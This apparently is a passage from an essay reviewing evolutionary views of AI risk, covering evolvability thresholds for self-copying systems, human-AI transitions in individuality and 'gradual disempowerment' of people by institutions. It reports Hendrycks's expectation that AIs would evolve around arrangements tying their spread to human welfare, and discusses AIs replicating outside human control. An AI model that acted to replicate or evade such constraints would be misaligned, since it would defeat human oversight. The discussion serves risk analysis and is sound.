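Evolutionary biologists have begun to treat selection on AI systems as a problem in their own field. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) responds to an article in which Müller, Steels and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry argue that "evolvable AI" should count as a distinct class of risk. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" settings, where people remain in control, from open "ecosystem" settings. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral machines.

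Rana and Singh find the distinction useful but object that regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that covers the whole system of agents around a model, not just the model. This would fill a gap in present tests. AISI's tasks measure whether a model can make a copy, but a regulator would also need to know whether the copies meet Lewontin's conditions. A system could score low on copying and still evolve if people copied it without paying much attention.

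*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* raises the possibility of people and AI systems merging into something new. Biologists use the term *transition in individuality* for events such as the origin of animals from single cells, after which selection acted on whole bodies as well as on the cells inside them. Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith had argued that humans are already the product of a major transition, because language changed how information passes between generations. The paper is stricter, also requiring a new and clearly defined unit of selection to emerge at a higher level.

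People and AI systems are far from meeting this condition at present, because each can reproduce without the other. A company can copy a chatbot whether or not its users have children. A cell in a human body is much less independent, which is largely why its interests match the body's. Hendrycks also considered allowing AIs to spread only if people did well. He expected AIs to evolve around any such arrangement, since they would work more efficiently without people.

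### When the breeder changes

Boudry and Friederich's reassurance holds only if the breeders continue to want systems that are good for people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they can't function without them. Alexander had already made this point about companies, which need workers and customers. Governments likewise need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions may continue to grow while depending less on people.

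Suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from people's work (the figures here are invented). A general strike could cost it most of its income, so it has a strong reason to keep people reasonably content. If machines do nearly all the work and people's wages provide only 5% of revenue, the same strike hardly matters. The government may still hold elections, but it has lost one of its main reasons to respect the result. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses of human influence can reinforce each other, because economic power influences politics and culture, and both influence the economy in turn.

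This could happen even if no AI system were selfish or disobedient. Every system could do exactly what its owner wants, while the owner becomes an institution with little need for people. In Boudry and Friederich's terms, the machines would still be domesticated, but their breeders would be institutions of this kind. Critch's production web is similar, although Kulveit and colleagues apply the reasoning to governments and culture as well as companies.

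Selection among institutions could speed this up. A company that replaces its staff with AI may take business from one that doesn't, and a state with an automated army may threaten one without. Yudkowsky's objection to treating corporations as evolving applies here too, but the argument holds with competition and little heredity, because a government can copy a rival's successful policy in a year. Governments can also agree on limits, and people who still have votes and property can demand them. Delay makes this harder, because people lose the power to impose limits as the process continues.
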